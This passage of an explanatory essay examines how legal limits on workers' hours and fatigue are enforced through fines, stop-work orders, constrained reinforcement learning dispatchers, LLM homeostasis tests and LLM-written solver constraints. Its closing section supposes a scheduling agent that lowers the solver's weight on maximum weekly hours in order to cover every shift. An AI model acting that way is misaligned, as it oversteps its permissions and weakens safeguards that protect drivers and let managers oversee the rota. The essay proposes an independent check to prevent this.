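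fine per hour > value of an hour / chance of being caught

At Christmas, that means more than €2,400 an hour. If inspectors caught 20% of breaches, €600 an hour would be the threshold.

A flat €1,000 fine per breach would be worse, because it would encourage firms to exceed the limit by more. The expected cost is still €50, so one extra hour on a quiet day loses the firm €20, but five extra hours gain it €100. US trucking rules partly address this incentive, since regulators can treat driving more than three hours over the limit as egregious and seek the maximum penalty.

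In warehouses, the amounts are much too small. The most that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could fine a company for one serious violation was $16,131 in 2024, and rose to $16,550 in January 2025. Suppose that Elderwand's limit of 1,940 picks became law, and that a warehouse with 100 pickers would need 24 more to comply, each costing $45,000 a year. Breaking the limit would save it $1.08 million a year. If the chance of an inspection is 5% a year and half of inspections lead to the maximum fine, the expected cost is:

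0.05 × 0.5 × $16,550 = about $414 a year

The fine would have to exceed $43 million to offset the saving. The fine for a wilful or repeated violation can be up to ten times that for a serious one, but that raises the expected cost only to about $4,100. California's quota fines came to $100 per violation, but there were so many violations that the total was more than 350 times OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation.

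Companies also pay for injuries through compensation, lawsuits and staff turnover, and many managers obey the law without working out the odds. The day-care experiment suggests that a small fine could weaken that habit. So the $414 figure shows only that the fine gives a warehouse almost no reason to stay within the limit, not that the warehouse would break it.

Once OSHA has ordered a company to fix a hazard, the company has a much stronger incentive to do so. Failing to comply can cost up to $16,550 a day, while the warehouse in the example saves about $3,000 a day. But OSHA normally fines a company for no more than 30 days, for a total of $496,500, which is less than half a year's savings. A company that appeals in good faith also doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case is over.

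Fines are larger in data protection. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Breaches of the Platform Work Directive's rules on data, transparency and human review can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That ceiling doesn't cover undue pressure under Article 12, for which each country sets its own penalties, so a platform could be fined more for concealing its weights than for using weights that exhaust its couriers.

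### Orders to stop work

An officer who finds an American lorry driver over the hours limit can order the driver off the road until they have rested. Unlike a fine, this gives the driver the missing rest. It is also a better deterrent in the busy season. If Karin had to stop for ten hours of working time, the firm would lose €300 on a quiet day and €1,200 before Christmas. With r as the value of an hour, breaking the limit by k hours doesn't pay if:

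chance of being caught × 10 × r > k × r

The r cancels, so the deterrent is as strong at Christmas as in a quiet month. But officers would have to catch more than 10% of breaches to deter one extra hour, and more than half to deter five. Electronic logs help by letting an officer at the roadside check the previous week as well as the current shift.

In New South Wales, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice halting an activity that poses a serious and imminent risk. These notices have traditionally covered physical danger, but Allens' *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025) describes SafeWork NSW using one over a psychological risk. OSHA has to ask a federal court to stop work that presents an imminent danger. Under the European directive, if automated decisions have infringed people's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include switching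 the system off. The platform must also give the staff who oversee the system the authority to override its decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

An order to stop work suits a driver in the fifteenth hour of a shift better than a warehouse picker whose back may give out next year, because an inspector would struggle to show that the picker's danger was imminent. Stopping a whole service can also harm other people, which is why India's regulator relaxed its pilot rest rules when passengers were stranded. For strain that builds slowly, an improvement notice with a deadline is more practical. Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm, expects SafeWork NSW to start with education and improvement notices, and says the regulator has committed to hiring about 20 specialist inspectors whose work will include digital systems. A notice could require a warehouse to slow its pace of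 work by a set date, with a fine for each day the company is late.

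## Learned dispatchers and AI agents

A planner can enter a legal limit into an ordinary solver as a hard constraint. This is harder with a learned dispatcher, a program that assigns work according to what scored well in training. These programs are usually trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out decisions, mostly in a simulator, and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The result is a *policy*, which turns each situation into a decision. A policy contains no list of rules that a planner can read or edit, so developers have to build a limit on hours into the training or use other software to enforce it afterwards.

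### A cap on the average

Researchers usually write such a limit into a *constrained Markov decision process*. For the delivery firm, the state might be the parcels waiting and the hours Karin has driven today. The actions are to give her another route or send her home. Each action earns a reward and adds to a cost, and leads to a new state with some probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so if Karin's short sleep last night matters, the state has to include it. Training then looks for the policy that solves:

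maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

If the reward is the firm's earnings, the cost is the hours in a shift and d is 10, this caps the average shift at ten hours rather than every shift, because the limit applies to the expected cost. Suppose an hour of Karin's work is worth €120 on half the days and €30 on the others, and shifts can last from six to 14 hours.

| Policy | Busy day | Quiet day | Average shift | Average earnings per day |
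|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hours every day | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h | €750 |
| Hours follow demand | 14 h | 6 h | 10 h | €930 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint, and training favours the one with 14-hour days because it earns €180 more. A six-hour shift on Tuesday doesn't reduce a driver's fatigue in the fourteenth hour of Monday's shift. If the firm averages over its drivers as well, Karin could work 14 hours every day while Olle works six.

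*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical day had 50. A cap of 50 cases a day, averaged over a five-day week, would have allowed that day if the other four had 22 cases each.

Reinforcement learning often also discounts future rewards and costs, giving less weight to later ones. With a discount of 1% an hour, a 14-hour shift counts as only 13.1 hours, and the last hour, when accidents are most likely, gets the least weight. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by not discounting the workload.

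### Limits on each shift and on the longest shifts

The most direct remedy is to filter the actions available to the policy. Once Karin has driven for eight hours, the software removes every route of more than two hours from the list before the policy chooses. The filter has to count the drive back to the depot and leave a margin for traffic. It works whatever the policy has learned, but it can enforce limits only on what the software measures.

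Conventional solvers can enforce such limits over many overlapping periods, but this takes a lot of computation. *An iterative Constraint Programming approach to integrate maximum workload constraints* (Terrien and Briand, 2026) schedules jobs for operators under rules such as at most two shifts in any three. Given 45 minutes per problem, its best method found a provably optimal schedule for 205 of 702 artificial problems, while a comparison model in IBM's commercial solver did so for 35. These figures understate how often a solver could produce a usable schedule, because a firm doesn't need proof that its schedule is the best possible.

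A filter can't guarantee that Karin finishes on time if a road closes. When hours are uncertain, a planner can limit the chance of a long shift or the average length of the longest shifts. The second measure, an average of the worst cases, is called *conditional value at risk*. The table applies both measures to three policies.

| Policy | Average | Shifts over 10 h | Average of the longest 10% | Longest |
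|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 h every day | 10 h | none | 10 h | 10 h |
| 14 h and 6 h alternately | 10 h | 50% | 14 h | 14 h |
| 9.5 h on 19 days in 20, then 15 h | 9.8 h | 5% | 12.25 h | 15 h |

The policy in the bottom row satisfies a rule that at most 5% of shifts may run over ten hours, and it would still do so if the 15-hour shift lasted 20 hours. The average of the longest tenth of shifts would then rise from 12.25 to 14.75 hours, so a limit on that average pushes the software to shorten the longest shifts. Such a limit still permits some very long shifts, and only a limit on every shift keeps them out of the plan.

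### How a penalty weight rises and falls in training

Training commonly enforces an average cap with a penalty weight, which is the multiplier of the Lagrangian. Instead of asking a planner for the weight, the software adjusts it after each round:

new weight = old weight + step × (average hours − 10), but never below zero

If shifts are too long, the weight rises and long shifts become less attractive. If they are too short, it falls. Suppose that the value of an extra hour of Karin's work declines steadily, from €150 at the start of her shift to nothing after 15 hours. With a penalty weight on every hour, the best shift is:

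hours = 15 − weight / 10

A weight of €50 therefore gives ten hours. The table starts from zero and assumes that the policy adapts fully between updates.

| Update | Weight, step of 5 | Shift | Weight, step of 15 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 15 h | €0 | 15 h |
| 1 | €25 | 12.5 h | €75 | 7.5 h |
| 2 | €37.50 | 11.3 h | €37.50 | 11.3 h |
| 3 | €43.75 | 10.6 h | €56.25 | 9.4 h |
| 4 | €46.88 | 10.3 h | €46.88 | 10.3 h |

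The small step brings the shift down gradually, and every shift on the way is too long. The large step overshoots and swings between long shifts and short ones. In both cases, the weight can rise only because shifts exceed the limit. To get from zero to €50, the excesses minus the shortfalls have to add up to:

total excess = 50 / step

That is ten hours with a step of 5 and a little over three hours with a step of 15, where short shifts offset some of the long ones. Zhang and colleagues start their weights at 0.001, so the limits have almost no influence at first.

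In a simulator, these violations hurt nobody, but conditions can change after the firm starts using the policy. If every hour is worth €40 more at Christmas, the old weight of €50 gives a 14-hour shift. A firm that froze the weight after training has the same problem as with any fixed penalty. A firm that keeps updating it each week, with a step of 5, gets shifts of 14, 12, 11 and 10.5 hours. In January the extra €40 is gone but the weight has risen to €87.50, so Karin's shift drops to just over six hours and she loses income after already losing sleep in December.

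### Fatigue in simulated teams and real ones

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy that decides whether a person or an AI classifier should label each image in a series. The state includes the number of images the person has already labelled. The reward is for correct labels, and two penalty weights keep the person's expected share of the work within a range, such as 55% to 65%. The system generally labelled more images correctly than earlier methods at the same share of human work.

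These experiments simulated human fatigue with a formula in which accuracy improved during a short warm-up and then declined. In the tests on a standard set of 100 image types, the simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy and could eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. The AI classifier was about 65% accurate, so within the policy's workload range, the reward favours relieving people once they become less accurate than the classifier. If the classifier were only 40% accurate, the same reward would favour keeping an exhausted person at work. The simulation also resets fatigue completely between sessions, so it can't represent sleep loss that builds up over a week.

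Research on robots more often aims to limit fatigue for the worker's sake. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes an assembly system that gives tasks to the robot when a worker's fatigue exceeds a safe limit and returns them once the worker has recovered. In *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025), a model of warehouse picking, a penalty lowers the robot's score if the worker's modelled fatigue passes a threshold. The penalty seems to be a fixed amount. If so, the score gives the robot no further incentive to help once the worker is over the threshold. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) found few studies of adaptive planning that focused on workers' wellbeing and motivation.

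Constantly adjusting how work is divided between a person and a robot may increase the person's perceived workload. In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), participants managed tanks while working with a mobile robot, then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The median rating was 40.0 when the robot always drove itself, 65.3 and 71.0 under two learned policies, and 61.2 when the allocation was random. Some participants preferred the robot to always drive itself because they could rely on it and concentrate on the tanks.

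The robot's self-driving mode was also the easiest for participants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability. Participants didn't report feeling more fatigued after the experiment either. But a policy that improves a team's performance can leave its human members with a heavier workload.

No published field study seems to have tested whether a learned dispatcher with a fatigue limit reduces tiredness or injuries among drivers, couriers or warehouse workers. Simulated results are a weak substitute, because training can favour decisions whose fatigue the formula underestimates, just as a search over rosters can. If the simulator takes its delivery times from couriers' recent records, the dispatcher may also learn from deadlines that have already become shorter.

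### Needs with a healthy range

Many bodily needs have a lower and an upper limit. People need food but can eat too much, and a long layover can leave a crew more tired than a shorter one. Karin's working week has a similar range if she needs 35 hours to pay her rent and becomes unsafe after 45. An objective that always rewards more work pushes her over the upper limit, while one that always rewards more rest takes away her income.

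Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has built tests of whether AI systems can keep quantities within such ranges. The tests in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) placed software agents in a small grid world. More food was always better in one test, while in another an agent lost points if its food level was too low or too high. Each episode lasted 400 steps. The table shows average scores from the November 2025 version.

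| Agent | More food is better | Food has a healthy range |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN, a reinforcement learner | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The DQN agent and GPT-4o mini were excellent at collecting food but no better than random at keeping it in range. They could evidently reach the food, so they probably had trouble stopping. The DQN agent had about a million training steps in each of 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini had a single trial, so GPT-4o mini's score is much less certain.

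*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave language models only numbers. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a quantity, which also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The random change averaged −1, so adding one unit a step kept the level roughly steady. The model earned a point for each unit it added. It lost nothing within ten units of the target but lost 110 points at 11 units above it, so overshooting that range was never worthwhile. Every gain and loss was reported to the model separately.

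Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten trials each with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models mostly kept a single quantity within its range. With two independent quantities, they often controlled both for tens of steps, then pushed one far above its range or neglected the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some trials succeeded to the end, but models usually didn't recover once they had begun to fail. In a related test of balancing two goals, an explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but the models still failed occasionally.

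One proposed explanation is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. A scheduler might keep giving Karin long shifts because it has given her long shifts before, even after her hours have passed the limit. The trials don't establish the cause. Both models are small ones from 2024, so newer models may do much better. Still, even a small firm has to keep several people's hours in range at once, and a test of 100 steps covers little more than three months of daily decisions.

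### Language models that write the constraints

A language model can turn a manager's written instructions into an optimisation problem and leave a solver to choose the shifts. Whether the schedule stays within operators' physiological limits then depends on the model including every constraint and writing it correctly.

Constraints seem to be the hardest part of an optimisation problem for language models to write. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten kinds of optimisation problem. When the models used a solver, accuracy held up well as problems grew, and writing the constraints was the main bottleneck. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a system that searches for and corrects modelling errors. In the 40 test problems the system still got wrong, 28 errors arose in the mathematical model, and 15 of those were in the constraints. *SemOPT* points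 out that constraints often carry requirements that a problem description only implies. A manager who asks for the cheapest cover next week, for example, may not mention that drivers need sleep.

*Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that missing constraints accounted for 37.3% of errors on one set of test problems and 20.0% on another. If a model got 10% of the first set wrong, it would have left out a constraint in about 4% of all the problems in that set.

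A wrong formulation can also give the correct optimal value. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check 6,292 formulations written by language models. Among those with the correct optimal value, up to 31.1% had a structural error, depending on the model. Suppose a manager asks for 11 hours of rest between shifts and the language model omits the rule. In a test week when everyone works from 08:00 to 16:00, all drivers get 16 hours off anyway, so the cost is correct and nobody notices. The error appears when a driver finishes at 22:00 and the cheapest plan has them start again at 06:00.

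Some errors weaken a rule instead of removing it. In one example from Li and colleagues, an exact number becomes a maximum. If "exactly two days off a week" becomes "at most two", the solver can schedule a week with no days off. ASTOR, the system Goel and colleagues tested, made a similar mistake when it turned rankings into weighted sums.

None of these tests measures how often language models drop or soften rules about rest in particular. Even a good overall score could hide the problem. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes measuring *constraint recall*, the share of required constraints that a model includes:

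recall = correct constraints included / all constraints required

A model that writes nine of ten constraints scores 90%, whether the missing one concerns van colours or sleep. A planner can test each important limit with a small problem in which the cheapest plan would break that limit. If the solver returns that plan, the limit is missing or too weak.

### Agents in charge of real schedules

An AI agent could go further and collect staff requests, run the solver, publish the rota and change it when somebody is ill. There seems to be no public field evidence on how such agents affect staff's hours, rest or injuries. Companies may be using them without publishing the results, since they have little reason to do so.

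Current simulations of delivery work may not account for fatigue. *LLM-DR* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play 60 riders handling a stream of 8,656 real orders from Beijing. The simulation tracks each rider's location, earnings, distance and recent deliveries, but has no variable for fatigue, so a rider's thirtieth order is no more tiring than the first. The aim was to study how riders move around a city, and the simulation is reasonable for that, but a company that used it to choose a dispatch policy would get no warning if the policy exhausted people.

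An agent's permissions matter as much as its training. If it can edit the solver's settings, a request to "cover every shift this week" could lead it to lower the weight on maximum weekly hours, much as a manager can with Workday's sliders. A firm can prevent this by having a separate program, which the agent can't change, check every shift and rest period the agent proposes before anyone receives the rota. The agent would then have to report any shift it couldn't cover to a manager, who could find another driver or cancel the route.
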